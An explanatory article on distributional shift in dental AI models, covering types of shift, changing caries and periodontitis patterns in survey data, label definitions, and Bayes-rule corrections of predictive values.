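# Distributional shift in dental AI: how changing disease patterns cause errors, and how to detect and correct them

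## What distributional shift means for a dental AI model

Distributional shift is any difference between the data developers used to train an AI model and the data the model processes in use. Medical papers often call it dataset shift, and shift that develops over time where the model is used is usually called drift. For a dental model, the data are X-rays or questionnaire answers, together with their diagnoses. A model trained on adults with a lot of untreated decay may be used to read the X-rays of teenagers who have very little. Its error rates among the teenagers can then be quite different from those its developer measured, even though the software hasn't changed.

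### From an X-ray to a flag

Most dental AI models search X-rays for disease. A bitewing X-ray shows the crowns of the upper and lower back teeth together, and dentists take it mainly to find caries (tooth decay) between neighbouring teeth. A periapical X-ray shows a few teeth at full length, down to the root tips. A panoramic X-ray shows both jaws at once, but the teeth overlap in the image. Models search these images for caries, loss of the bone that holds the teeth, and periapical lesions. Bone loss is the main X-ray sign of periodontitis, the advanced form of gum disease. Periapical lesions are dark areas around a root tip where bone has disappeared, usually because the inside of the tooth is infected. A single product can look for all three, and *Assessment of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software* tested one such product on periapical X-rays in 2025.

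*Artificial intelligence for dental caries diagnosis* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides model output into classification (a verdict on a whole image or tooth), detection (a box around each suspected lesion) and segmentation (a pixel-by-pixel outline). It also lists risk prediction, where a model estimates who is likely to develop caries and can use answers about diet, brushing and fluoride instead of images.

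A dental AI model is trained on past X-rays on which dentists have marked disease. These marks are called labels. *From remote screening to precision prevention*, a 2026 review, cites bitewing studies that used between 112 and 8,539 images. The model is a long formula, often with millions of adjustable numbers. For each training image, the computer calculates a probability of disease, compares it with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers freeze the numbers. In the clinic, the model calculates a probability from a new X-ray, such as 0.62 for caries on a lower molar. If the probability exceeds a threshold chosen by the maker or the clinic, the software flags the tooth.

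The labels are mostly clinicians' opinions. Microscope sections of extracted teeth would show whether a lesion was there, but Wang and colleagues point out that these are hard to obtain at scale, so the reference standard, the diagnosis against which people score the model, is usually agreement among several clinicians. The model's fixed weights also reflect the training patients, including how common disease was among them. If faint grey shadows in the training set were usually caries, the model will continue to assign a high probability of caries to such shadows.

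### One hundred teeth

Suppose a model reads 100 teeth, of which 20 are carious, so the prevalence is 20% of teeth. The prevalence per patient could differ, because those 20 teeth could belong to 20 patients or to four. Suppose also that the model performs at the average that *Examining the diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting dental caries*, a 2025 umbrella review, calculated from 29,423 diagnostic tests.

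| | Carious | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased teeth that the model flags, here 17 of 20, or 85%. Specificity is the share of healthy teeth that it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged teeth that have the disease, here 17 of 25, or 68%. About one flag in three is therefore a false alarm, even though sensitivity and specificity are fairly high. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single column of the table, but PPV uses both columns, so it depends on how many of the teeth are carious.

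All three figures hold for one threshold. With a lower threshold, the software flags more carious teeth and more healthy ones, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Discrimination is how well the model's probabilities rank diseased teeth above healthy ones, and it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The usual measure is the AUC. There are 1,600 ways to pair one of the 20 carious teeth with one of the 80 healthy ones, and an AUC of 0.90 means that the carious tooth has the higher probability in 1,440 of those pairs. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks teeth no better than chance.

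Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among teeth that a well-calibrated model gives a 30% probability of caries, about 30 in 100 turn out to be carious. A model can rank teeth well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the probabilities are then half what they should be, and many teeth drop below the threshold.

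The 85% and 90% make the arithmetic easy but are not estimates for any particular product. The umbrella review cautions against mixing panoramic with bitewing results. Chaple Gil, Suazo Galdames and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, chose not to calculate an average. In the 12 reports that gave exact counts, sensitivity ranged from 36% to 94% and specificity from 70% to 98%. They rated all 28 studies in their review at high risk of bias, and only five had used external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a different place or period than those in the training data. Results for periapical lesions also vary widely, with sensitivity from 65% to 100% and specificity from 62% to 100% in *Application and performance of artificial intelligence-based models*, a 2025 review of 28 articles.

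### Which part of the data changes

Call the model's input X and the diagnosis Y. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of input and diagnosis occurs. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, write one such distribution for training and another for use, and speak of shift whenever outside factors make the two disagree. The joint distribution splits into parts in two ways:

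P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs. P(Y|X) is the probability of the diagnosis given the input, which is what the model tries to estimate. P(Y) is the prevalence of disease. P(X|Y) is what diseased and healthy teeth look like. The types of shift differ in which of these changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. A practice that takes on the residents of a nursing home will see many more crowns, root fillings and missing teeth, but a given shadow on a given tooth still calls for the same diagnosis. When the cause is a new sensor, new software or a new exposure setting, the change is called acquisition shift. Castro and colleagues note that a change in the population alone should not harm a model that gives the right answer for every input, provided the training data covered the inputs it now gets. That condition is hard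 to meet. *From Algorithmic Performance to Clinical Translation*, a 2026 review of dental imaging AI, found that models often kept only part of their performance on outside data, and lists device type, imaging protocol and dentition status among the likely influences.

In prevalence shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a school fluoride programme might halve the number of carious molars without changing how the remaining lesions look. The model's probabilities would no longer be valid, even though the disease looks the same. Suppose a faint shadow appears on 30% of carious teeth and 10% of healthy ones. Among the 100 teeth above, 20 are carious, so 6 carious and 8 healthy teeth show the shadow, and 43% of the teeth with it are carious. If only 10 of the 100 teeth are carious, 3 carious and 9 healthy teeth show it, and the figure falls to 25%. A model that hasn't been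 updated still gives 43%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) illustrates the opposite case with an outbreak, in which the symptoms of the disease do not change but a person who has them is now more likely to be ill.

Concept shift is a change in which diagnosis is correct for a given input. Dentists now stage periodontitis under a 2018 classification, and bone loss on X-rays is central to that staging, as *Bridging the Implementation Gap*, a 2026 review, explains. A model trained on diagnoses from before the change would keep reproducing the old categories, even though the same X-ray now calls for a different diagnosis. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the most severe form of shift. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy unless someone knows how the definition changed, and they expect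 people may have to relabel at least part of the data.

Textbooks describe concept shift as a change in P(Y|X). But prevalence shift also changes P(Y|X), as the shadow example shows, so the formula alone isn't enough to distinguish them. We also need to know whether the disease became rarer (prevalence shift) or the profession redefined it (concept shift).

A change in disease spectrum, the mix of early, advanced and treated disease, can count as different types of shift depending on how finely the labels divide the disease. If the share of carious teeth holds steady but most lesions are now confined to the enamel, a model with only the labels "healthy" and "carious" faces a change in P(X|Y), because carious teeth look different on average. The same change is a prevalence shift among the stages if Y is divided into "healthy", "early caries" and "advanced caries".

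*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) treats prevalence shift as the natural assumption for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. Castro and colleagues test whether this assumption holds by asking if editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. It would change a dentist's reading of an X-ray, which is the kind of label most dental models learn from, but not a laboratory result on a piece of tissue. When labels come from dentists' readings, a new group of dentists with stricter habits can produce what looks like a change in disease. For a questionnaire model, covariate shift is the more natural starting point because sugar and fluoride come before the caries.

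The names vary from source to source. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) uses yet another set and includes a scheme for rating how serious a drift is. The paper reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines and devices regulator.

| Shift | What changes | Other names |
|---|---|---|
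| Covariate shift | P(X) | population shift (Castro and colleagues); covariate drift (Rotalinti and colleagues) |
| Acquisition shift | P(X), through equipment or settings | domain shift |
| Prevalence shift | P(Y) | label shift, target shift, prior probability shift; target drift (Rotalinti and colleagues) |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X), through a new definition | annotation shift (Castro and colleagues); concept drift (Rotalinti and colleagues) |
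| Change in disease spectrum | P(X given Y) | close to conditional shift or manifestation shift |

Papers also draw the boundaries between types of shift differently. Rotalinti and colleagues classify a new threshold as concept drift, even though neither the patients nor the definition of the disease has changed. They classify the surge of cancers that followed the pause in screening during the COVID-19 pandemic as covariate drift, even though the prevalence of detected cancer had risen. When comparing two papers on shift, it is more reliable to check what changed in each than to go by the label.

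### Why the model gives no warning

A dental AI model's fixed formula turns any grid of pixels into a number between 0 and 1, without checking whether the image resembles the training images. Unless the maker has added a separate check, the model will give a probability for a bitewing from an unknown sensor, or even for a photograph that isn't an X-ray. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes how a system may perform badly on data unlike its training data and still report high confidence in its answers. One of the paper's examples is a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that no human inspects the case.

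The available measurement of this comes from chest X-rays rather than dental images. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, trained two models on 191,027 images from one hospital system and tested them on images from another. For the two conditions they studied, air and fluid around the lung, the AUC fell by 7 to 13 points. When the models were wrong at the second hospital, their average confidence was still between 0.70 and 0.83. The team then applied a standard correction, rescaling the probabilities to fit the home hospital's images, but average confidence in the wrong answers rose to between 0.74 and 0.86.

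Heat maps suggested one reason. In 15 of 18 confident and correct detections of air around the lung, one of the models had relied on the upper right lung, where the home hospital's cases probably clustered. It relied on the same region in all eight of its confident false alarms. The home test set had only 202 images, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The confidence figures come only from the second hospital, so they show that confident errors happen there, but not that the move made the models more confident.

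Not every model is overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older and newer image models, mostly on everyday photographs. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy. The effect was large in older models, which were already overconfident. Newer models started out underconfident and changed only a little, and one remained underconfident even under severe shift. The models ranked differently on four sets of medical images, where the type of architecture mattered more than its age. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a model's generation how it will behave on unfamiliar dental images.

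The clinic's own records are slow to reveal the model's errors. As Castro and colleagues point out, the cases a model analyzes in use do not come with confirmed diagnoses. A dentist who trusts the model will not drill into an unflagged tooth to check it, so a missed lesion is found only months or years later, if the patient returns to the same practice.

### From AI safety to clinical safety

Machine-learning researchers had studied dataset shift for years before Amodei and colleagues placed it among the practical problems of AI safety, next to questions such as how a robot can explore without causing damage. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, brought the term to the people who handle patient safety in hospitals. They put distributional shift first among the short-term issues, those that already apply to diagnostic software, and left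 the problems of self-directed systems for later. (Work on the overlap continues: *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) pairs each cause of shift with a specific safety problem.)

Challen and colleagues name three sources of mismatch: bias in the training set, change over time, and use in a different population. Developers often bias the training set deliberately, adding diseased cases until they are about as common as healthy ones, because models learn better that way. Without a later correction, the model will over-diagnose the rarer condition. A dental model trained on a collection in which half the cases are carious would have a prevalence shift from the start of its use.

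Changing disease patterns are a form of change over time. For this category, Challen and colleagues rely on one study, in which a hospital model for acute kidney injury produced more false positives as the condition became rarer. The study is from outside dentistry, but the shadow arithmetic above gives a general reason to expect the same in dental models. They also describe a sepsis model that was trained in intensive care and still performed well in a community hospital, so shift is a reason to check a model but doesn't prove that it has failed.

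Their most useful point is that dentists stop checking software that is usually right, especially when they are busy and near the end of a shift. A model is therefore most dangerous when it has been reliable for two years and is then used on different patients, because nobody is looking for errors any more. Their recommended design is fail-safe: the software should decline to give a prediction when its confidence is low or the input lies outside the training data.

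*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups the causes of dataset shift by what happens in a hospital rather than by which part of P(X,Y) changes. Its categories are changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. It uses "dataset shift" only when the mismatch makes the system perform worse, a narrower definition than Castro's. Under technology, it cites a hip-fracture model that depended on which scanner took the X-ray. Its main example of a changed population is the sepsis alarm at the University of Michigan Hospital, which staff switched off in April 2020 because patients early in the pandemic set off false alerts.

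Changes in behaviour are the kind of shift a dental clinic could most easily overlook, because patients' health need not change. In the supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues report that recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight when US hospitals got new billing codes for sepsis. The recorded prevalence of caries could also rise if an insurer began to pay for treating early enamel lesions.

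The letter also raises the question of whether disease incidence has changed among the patients for whom a clinic uses the model, and it recommends tracking the distribution of diagnoses over time. For a dental model, this requires a baseline record of which diseases the training patients had, how often, and at what stage.

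## Compare the disease in the training data with the disease in today's patients

Such a baseline fits on one page as a two-column table. One column describes the patients whose X-rays the developers used for training, and the other describes the patients the clinic sees now. The rows cover the differences that could cause wrong predictions: collection dates, ages, the prevalence of each disease, the disease spectrum, dental status (which teeth patients have, and which of them have fillings, crowns or root-canal fillings), and the definition of disease used for the labels.

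National surveys can show what a completed profile looks like. In the German Oral Health Study, dentists examine a new representative sample of the population every eight or nine years. Suppose a maker trained a model on a cross-section of Germans aged 65 to 74 in 2014, and a clinic used it on a cross-section of the same age group in 2023. *Caries experience and care in Germany* (Jordan, Meyer-Lueckel et al., 2025) gives the caries figures, and *Oral health in the elderly* (Samietz, Wöstmann et al., 2025) gives those for gum disease.

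| | Training data | Current patients |
|---|---|---|
| Collection date | 2014 | 2023 |
| Ages | 65–74 | 65–74 |
| Untreated caries, share of teeth | about 3% | about 2% |
| Root caries, treated or untreated, share of patients | 28.0% | 59.1% |
| Gum pockets of 6 mm or more, share of patients | 21.7% | 30.4% |
| Disease spectrum: teeth per patient with active root caries, and with filled roots | ask the maker | 0.4 and 1.5 |
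| Dental status: teeth per patient | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| Dental status: share of those teeth with a filling or single crown | 36% | 44% |
| Dental status: patients with no natural teeth | 12.4% | 5.0% |
| Definition of periodontitis | older index | 2018 stages |

The share of teeth with untreated caries hardly changed, from 0.5 of 16.9 teeth in 2014 to 0.4 of 19.4 in 2023. But the average patient had kept two and a half more teeth, and more of those teeth had fillings or crowns, which the caries figures don't show. Metal fillings appear white on an X-ray and can hide the tooth behind them, and caries at the edge of a filling looks different from caries on a tooth without one. A model could therefore make more errors on the 2023 images even though caries was no more common.

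### Units and definitions

Changing only the definition of caries can triple its measured prevalence. In England's 2023 adult oral health survey, examiners visited people at home and recorded caries at every depth. *Clinical oral health* (2025), the survey's chapter on these findings, uses different definitions to give four prevalences of caries in the crowns of the same teeth, each as a share of adults with at least one natural tooth.

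| What counts as caries | Adults affected |
|---|---|
| Cavities that reach the dentine (the layer under the enamel), or decay in the pulp | 21% |
| The above, plus visible decay in the dentine without a cavity | 41% |
| The above, plus cavities in the enamel | 45% |
| The above, plus visible changes in the enamel | 61% |

England's surveys up to 1988 used the narrowest definition, and those of 1998 and 2009 used the 41% definition, which the survey team calls obvious decay. If a maker trained a model on labels for open cavities and the clinic's dentists also chart enamel changes, the profile will show a large rise in caries even if there are no new lesions. Makers also use different definitions from one another. According to Dental Products Report's *Artificial Intelligence*, a trade article from about 2023, performance figures for caries detection are often for dentine, and a model trained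 on dentine cavities will not properly detect problems in enamel.

Prevalence also depends on whether it is counted per patient or per tooth. When enamel changes were excluded, 41% of English adults had caries, but only 5% of teeth did (an average of 1.3 carious teeth out of 25.9 per adult). When enamel changes were included, the figures were 61% of adults and 10% of teeth. Both columns should use the per-tooth figure for a model that flags individual teeth, and the per-patient figure for one that estimates a patient's risk. If a maker reports a prevalence of 40%, the clinic needs to know which unit was used to interpret it.

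### How dental disease has changed

The collection date matters because the typical patient's mouth has changed a lot within one dentist's career, and not always in the same direction.

| Measure | Earlier | Intermediate | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 12-year-olds who have never had caries | 41.8% (1997) | 81.3% (2014) | 77.6% (2023) |
| US, children aged 5–11 with untreated caries | 27% (1999–2004) | 16% (2009–10) | 15% (2017–March 2020) |
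| England, adults with obvious decay | 46% (1998) | 28% (2009) | 41% (2023) |
| Germany, missing teeth per person aged 65–74 | 17.6 (1997) | 11.1 (2014) | 8.6 (2023) |
| England, adults with no natural teeth | 28% (1978) | 6% (2009) | 2.5% (2023) |

In children, the large improvements came before about 2014 and then stopped. Jordan and colleagues suggest that current efforts can't take prevention any further among German 12-year-olds. They are cautious about the small decline since 2014 because the children in the 2023 sample were slightly older on average, which gave them more time to develop caries. Most of the remaining disease is early. The 12-year-olds had an average of 0.5 teeth with an active early lesion and only 0.2 decayed teeth. The disease is also concentrated among children whose parents have a low level of education. Only 59% of these children had never had caries, compared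 with 85% of those whose parents had a high level of education. A clinic that mainly treats children of parents with a low level of education has patients like those of the whole country at some point between 1997 and 2005.

The US figures, from the government statistics page *Oral Health*, follow a similar curve. They end in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the survey's fieldwork. CDC's *2024 Oral Health Surveillance Report* repeats a warning to be careful when comparing age groups' results from that shortened final round with those from earlier rounds.

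Among adults in England, the prevalence of obvious decay fell by 18 percentage points between 1998 and 2009, then rose by 13 between 2009 and 2023. The rise was largest at ages 65 to 74, from 21% to 44%, and smallest at ages 16 to 24, from 29% to 35%. Over the same period, the number of filled but otherwise sound teeth fell from 6.7 to 4.9 per adult, mostly among the middle-aged. A model trained on English X-rays from 2009 would therefore now be used on patients with more untreated decay and fewer fillings. Some of the rise in decay could be due to a change in examiners. According to the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities' *Data quality statement* (2025), the survey team could no longer recruit examiners from the community dental service, so it used newly qualified dentists, trainees, therapists and hygienists. A change in definition doesn't explain the rise, because the team recoded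 the 2023 findings to the 2009 criteria.

Germany had no such reversal. Adults aged 35 to 44 averaged 0.5 decayed teeth in every survey from 1997 to 2023, while their filled teeth fell from 11.7 to 6.8. A trend in one country therefore doesn't reliably predict the trend in another. Dental status also differs between places, for example between patients in Berlin and Lucknow.

Dental disease has changed the most in older adults. In 1997, a quarter of Germans aged 65 to 74 had no teeth, so they would hardly ever have appeared in a caries dataset. Now 95% have teeth, and many of those teeth have exposed roots, because gums recede with age and gum disease. Roots have no enamel, and caries develops differently there than on crowns. A model trained mostly on data from younger adults may have had very few examples of root caries.

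The size of the increase in root caries is less certain. The share of Germans aged 65 to 74 with root caries was 15.5% in 1997, then 45.0%, 28.0% and 59.1% in the next three surveys. Root caries develops over years, so its prevalence is unlikely to swing that much, and part of the change probably comes from how examiners recorded it. In Samietz and colleagues' table of trends, the share of exposed root surfaces with caries or a filling rose much more steadily, from 13.6% in 2005 to 17.0% and then 20.4%. Both measures include treated disease. In 2023, people in this age group had an average of 1.5 teeth with filled roots but only 0.4 with active root or recurrent caries, so 59.1% would be the wrong prevalence to use for a model that looks for untreated lesions.

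Worldwide, the number of people with untreated caries is growing even though the age-adjusted rate has fallen slightly. In the newest Global Burden of Disease estimates, 2.26 billion people had untreated caries in permanent teeth in 2023, up from 2.20 billion in 2019, and 509 million had it in their milk teeth (Bernabe, Marcenes and colleagues, 2026, *Global and regional progress towards reduced burden of oral conditions between 2019 and 2023*). Adjusted for age, the prevalence in permanent teeth fell by 2% over those four years, to about 27% of people. It also changed little over the longer term, falling by less than 3% between 1990 and 2021 (*Lip and Oral Cancer, Caries and Other Oral Conditions*). In high-income countries, the age-adjusted prevalence of untreated caries in milk teeth rose by 9%.

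These global figures are modelled. Where a country has no survey, the method estimates its figures from regional data and national indicators such as income. Bernabe and colleagues count caries only once there is a cavity in the dentine or the root, so the figures leave out early lesions. A maker can use the estimates to see that a model trained in one region may encounter different disease in another, but they are too coarse to fill in a clinic's own column.

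### The end of fluoridation in Utah and Florida

WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, reported that Utah became the first US state to stop adding fluoride to drinking water in May 2025, and that Florida's governor signed a similar ban on May 15. A change with a known date is useful for a profile because a clinic can work out which patients the change affects and when to expect a difference.

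So far there is a national projection but no measured effect in either state. CBS News reported on a model in JAMA Health Forum, built on survey data from 8,484 children and teenagers. The model projected that if the whole US stopped fluoridating, caries would rise by 7.5 percentage points, or 25.4 million cases, at a cost of $9.8 billion over five years. Families can replace some of the lost fluoride with supplements. Utah doesn't track supplement sales, according to KUER's *A year after Utah’s fluoride ban, education and awareness are the biggest changes* (2026), so nobody knows how many families have switched to them.

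KUER, a Utah public radio station, also spoke to James Bekker, a paediatric dentist who expects a visible difference only after five to seven years, especially in children whose adult teeth have not yet come in. The closest thing to a measured result in KUER's report is from Juneau, Alaska, where cavity-related procedures became more common after the city removed fluoride, particularly among children born after the change. That supports the direction of the projection, but the number of procedures can also rise when more children see a dentist or when dentists fill lesions earlier.

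The effect will also differ from town to town. About 43% of Utah's residents lost fluoridated water, so the majority saw no change. In 2024, only 66 of the 484 Utah water systems that reported data added fluoride, according to Fortune (2025). A clinic needs to know whether its local water supply changed before it expects any shift in disease.

Adding 7.5 percentage points to the right-hand column now would be a mistake, because that rise is only a projection. A Utah clinic whose patients lost fluoridated water can record the date of the change and then report children's caries by year of birth, since children born in 2025 and 2012 had different fluoride exposure while their teeth were forming. If the projection is right, the rise should appear first in the youngest groups, and an average over all patients could hide it for years.

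### New labels for periodontitis

An international workshop agreed on a new classification of periodontitis in 2017, and it came into use from 2018. It changed how patients were labelled without any change in their disease. The older Community Periodontal Index grades patients by their deepest pocket, the gap between gum and tooth that a dentist measures with a probe. The new stages depend mainly on how much of a tooth's support has been lost, measured at the gum or as bone loss on an X-ray, and on how many teeth the patient has lost to the disease. After treatment, pockets can become shallow again, but most of the lost bone doesn't grow back. A patient with successfully treated periodontitis can therefore have a mild grade on the index and still be in stage III or IV, the two most severe stages.

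Samietz and colleagues report results under both systems for Germans aged 65 to 74 in the 2023 survey. Under the older index, 30.4% had severe periodontitis. Under the new classification, 26.3% were in stage III and 26.4% in stage IV, 52.7% in total. Some of the gap may come from the examination, since the index used only selected teeth. Still, a clinic that compared "severe" in a model's training labels with stages III and IV in its own records could see a rise of about 22 percentage points in people whose gums had not changed.

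Real changes in disease can be seen only when the same definition is used at both dates. By the older index, the share of this age group with severe disease fell from 29.1% in 2005 to 21.7% in 2014, then rose to 30.4% in 2023, close to its 2005 level. *Trends in periodontal status* (2025), which draws on the same series of surveys, concludes that periodontal disease has become much less common over recent decades. The two findings are easier to reconcile given that older people now keep more teeth, and each extra tooth is another place where a deep pocket can form.

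The English survey team dealt with the new classification by recording enough detail to recode each mouth to the 2009 criteria. A clinic can do the same if its records give pocket depths and bone levels in millimetres. If they give only words such as "severe", a dentist has to reread at least a sample of the X-rays. A model that measures bone loss in millimetres avoids this problem because its measurements are the same under either classification.

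### Surveys, clinic records and insurance claims

Population surveys include people who never see a dentist, so they are the best source on disease in a country but may not represent a clinic's patients. They also miss much of the disease that X-rays reveal. England's examiners worked in people's homes with simple equipment and no X-rays, and the German examiners recorded caries between teeth only if it showed through to a visible surface. Survey prevalences are therefore likely to be too low for a model that reads bitewing X-rays. In England, only 28% of the households approached took part, and 1,619 people had an examination. The sample also excluded care homes, whose residents may have some of the most heavily treated mouths. The team weighted the results to match the adult population, but weighting cannot make up for leaving out care-home residents. The results came out in December 2025,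 more than a year and a half after the last examination.

Clinic records describe the people whose X-rays the model will read, so they are the right source for the right-hand column, but they shouldn't be used to estimate disease in a whole town. *The oral health of adults attending dental practices in England in 2018* reports that, among 14,270 patients examined, over a third of those from more deprived areas had untreated caries, compared with a fifth of those from less deprived areas. The household survey five years later found obvious decay in 54% of adults in the most deprived areas and 32% in the least deprived. The dates and methods differ, so the household survey's higher figures can't be attributed to attendance alone, but they are consistent with people who have more disease going to the dentist less. US figures for children also fit this pattern. Among those aged 5 to 11, 81% of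 children in poverty had seen a dentist in the past year, compared with 93% of those from families with incomes at least twice the poverty level, even though the poorer children were more than twice as likely to have untreated caries.

An emergency clinic would have the opposite bias, because its patients come in when they are in pain. A practice's mix of patients can also change without any change in the town's health, for example if the practice opens on Saturdays or accepts a new insurance plan. The profile should therefore count the patients whose X-rays go to the model, rather than all of the practice's patients.

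Once the software is running, dentists see the model's flags before they write down a diagnosis, so its errors can end up in the records that people later use to judge it. For a baseline without this influence, the clinic can use a random sample of records from before the installation. If 41% of patients in a sample of 400 have caries, the true share among the clinic's patients is probably within about 5 percentage points of that. The precision of per-tooth figures still depends more on the number of patients than on the number of teeth, because teeth in the same mouth tend to be in similar condition.

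Insurance claims are cheap and plentiful, but they record only treatment that someone paid for. A lesion that the dentist decided to watch leaves no claim for a filling, and neither does a cavity in someone who didn't see a dentist. Claims can therefore miss most of a population. WUSF reported that about 3 million children in Florida were eligible for dental care through public insurance in 2023, but only about 1.1 million received any. We can learn little about disease in the other 1.9 million by counting fillings in those claims.

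The direction of the bias depends on the insurer. The dentist and technology consultant Margaret Scarlett warns in Dental Products Report that claims over-represent people with jobs and regular access to dental care, and that models trained on them repeat the mistakes dentists made with those patients. Her description fits employer insurance, but claims to Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, come from patients who are more likely to have caries. Before entering a figure from claims in either column, the clinic should find out who the insurer covers, which treatments it pays for, and whether those rules changed during the period.

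### When the maker does not disclose its training data

The left-hand column, for the training data, is often harder to fill. According to Dental Products Report, many companies get their images from a small group of dentists, from practices outside the US or from insurance claims, and the buyer may never learn which. Scarlett would like a label, like the one on a can of soup, that gives the origin of the data and the date of the last update. Until makers provide one, a clinic can fill in the right-hand column of the profile and ask them to complete the left. A maker that won't release images can still give their dates, the patients' ages and the share of teeth with each label in the training data.

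The US Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of the devices it has cleared. These include performance data from the evaluation study, so they can provide some information about the patients on whom the maker tested the model. The test data are separate from the training data, and the test patients may well have been selected more carefully. Some summaries contain little detail, because a company can also obtain clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

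If the maker gives only a country and a period, a national survey can suggest the likely dental status and the definitions used at the time. It cannot establish the prevalence in the training set, because developers often add extra diseased cases. The clinic should write "unknown" in the prevalence cell and ask whether the maker later adjusted the model's probabilities to a realistic prevalence.

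An undisclosed definition of caries is easier to investigate. A dentist can choose a few dozen X-rays that colleagues agree show caries only in the enamel, add some with clear cavities in the dentine, and run them through the software. If the model flags nearly all the cavities and almost none of the enamel lesions, its makers probably trained it on cavities or set a threshold that excludes early disease. The clinic then knows whether to compare the model's results with its own prevalence of dentine cavities or of all caries, including enamel lesions.

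## Calculate what a change in prevalence does to the predictions

Once the profile contains an old and a new prevalence, a clinic can use simple arithmetic to estimate how the change will affect the model's predictions, before testing the model on local patients. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the share of flags that will be correct and a corrected probability for each patient. Both results are reliable only if diseased and healthy patients each look the same on X-rays as before.

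Suppose a model flags patients whose X-rays show caries. In the training data, 40% of patients had caries, but in the clinic that now uses the model, 10% do. Sensitivity is 0.85 and specificity is 0.90, as in the example of the 100 teeth, but here they are calculated per patient instead of per tooth.

### From prevalence to PPV

Call the prevalence π, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp. The share of all patients who have caries and get a flag is Se × π. The share who are healthy but get a flag anyway is (1 − Sp) × (1 − π). PPV is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

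PPV = (Se × π) / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π))

For the training patients, this is 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.06) = 0.85. For the clinic's patients, it is 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.09), or about 0.49. Dentists used to trusting the flags would now find about half of them wrong.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 40% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with caries | 400 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 340 | 85 |
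| Missed | 60 | 15 |
| Healthy patients | 600 | 900 |
| False alarms | 60 | 90 |
| Correct results overall | 880 | 895 |
| PPV | 0.85 | 0.49 |

PPV falls mainly because correct flags drop from 340 to 85, while false alarms rise only from 60 to 90. Accuracy improves slightly, from 88% to 89.5%, because more patients are now healthy and the model is better at clearing healthy patients than at finding caries. A clinic that looked only at accuracy would therefore miss the fall in PPV.

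The same calculation is shorter in odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). For a flag, the likelihood ratio is Se / (1 − Sp), here 0.85 / 0.10 = 8.5. At 40% prevalence, a flag raises the odds from 0.67 to 5.67, which is a probability of 0.85. At 10% prevalence, the same flag raises the odds from 0.11 to only 0.94, which is a probability of 0.49.

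A fall in prevalence lowers PPV more when prevalence is already low. Going from 50% to 40% reduces it by less than 5 percentage points, but going from 10% to 5% reduces it by 18. This is especially relevant to models that flag individual teeth. Among older Germans, the share of teeth with untreated caries fell from about 3% to about 2%. With the same sensitivity and specificity per tooth, that small drop would lower PPV from 21% to 15%.

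At low prevalence, improving specificity also raises PPV much more than improving sensitivity does. In the clinic with 10% prevalence, a model that found every case of caries would have a PPV of only 0.53 if its specificity stayed at 0.90. Raising specificity to 0.95 without changing sensitivity would give a PPV of 0.65.

The result is only as precise as the prevalence estimate. If a clinic finds caries in 40 of 400 randomly chosen patients, the true prevalence is probably between 7% and 13%, so PPV could be as low as 0.39 or as high as 0.56. It's better to report that range than 0.49 alone.

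### Correcting a predicted probability

PPV is an average over all flagged patients. It includes those whose X-rays show an obvious cavity and those who only just crossed the threshold. To see what happens to one patient's prediction, apply Bayes' rule to that patient's X-ray, x:

odds of caries given x = [P(x | caries) / P(x | healthy)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio of this particular X-ray, meaning how many times more often such an image occurs in patients with caries than in healthy ones. If both groups look as they did before, this ratio is the same in the training data and in the clinic. Only the prevalence odds in the second bracket have changed. Dividing the equation for the new patients by the equation for the old ones therefore cancels the likelihood ratio:

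new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

In the example, the new prevalence odds are 1/9 and the old ones are 2/3, so the correction divides every patient's odds by 6. Suppose the model gives a patient a 0.60 probability of having caries. The odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. Dividing by 6 gives odds of 0.25, or a probability of 0.20, so the patient probably doesn't have caries, although the uncorrected prediction was that they probably did.

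| Model's output | Corrected for 10% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 |

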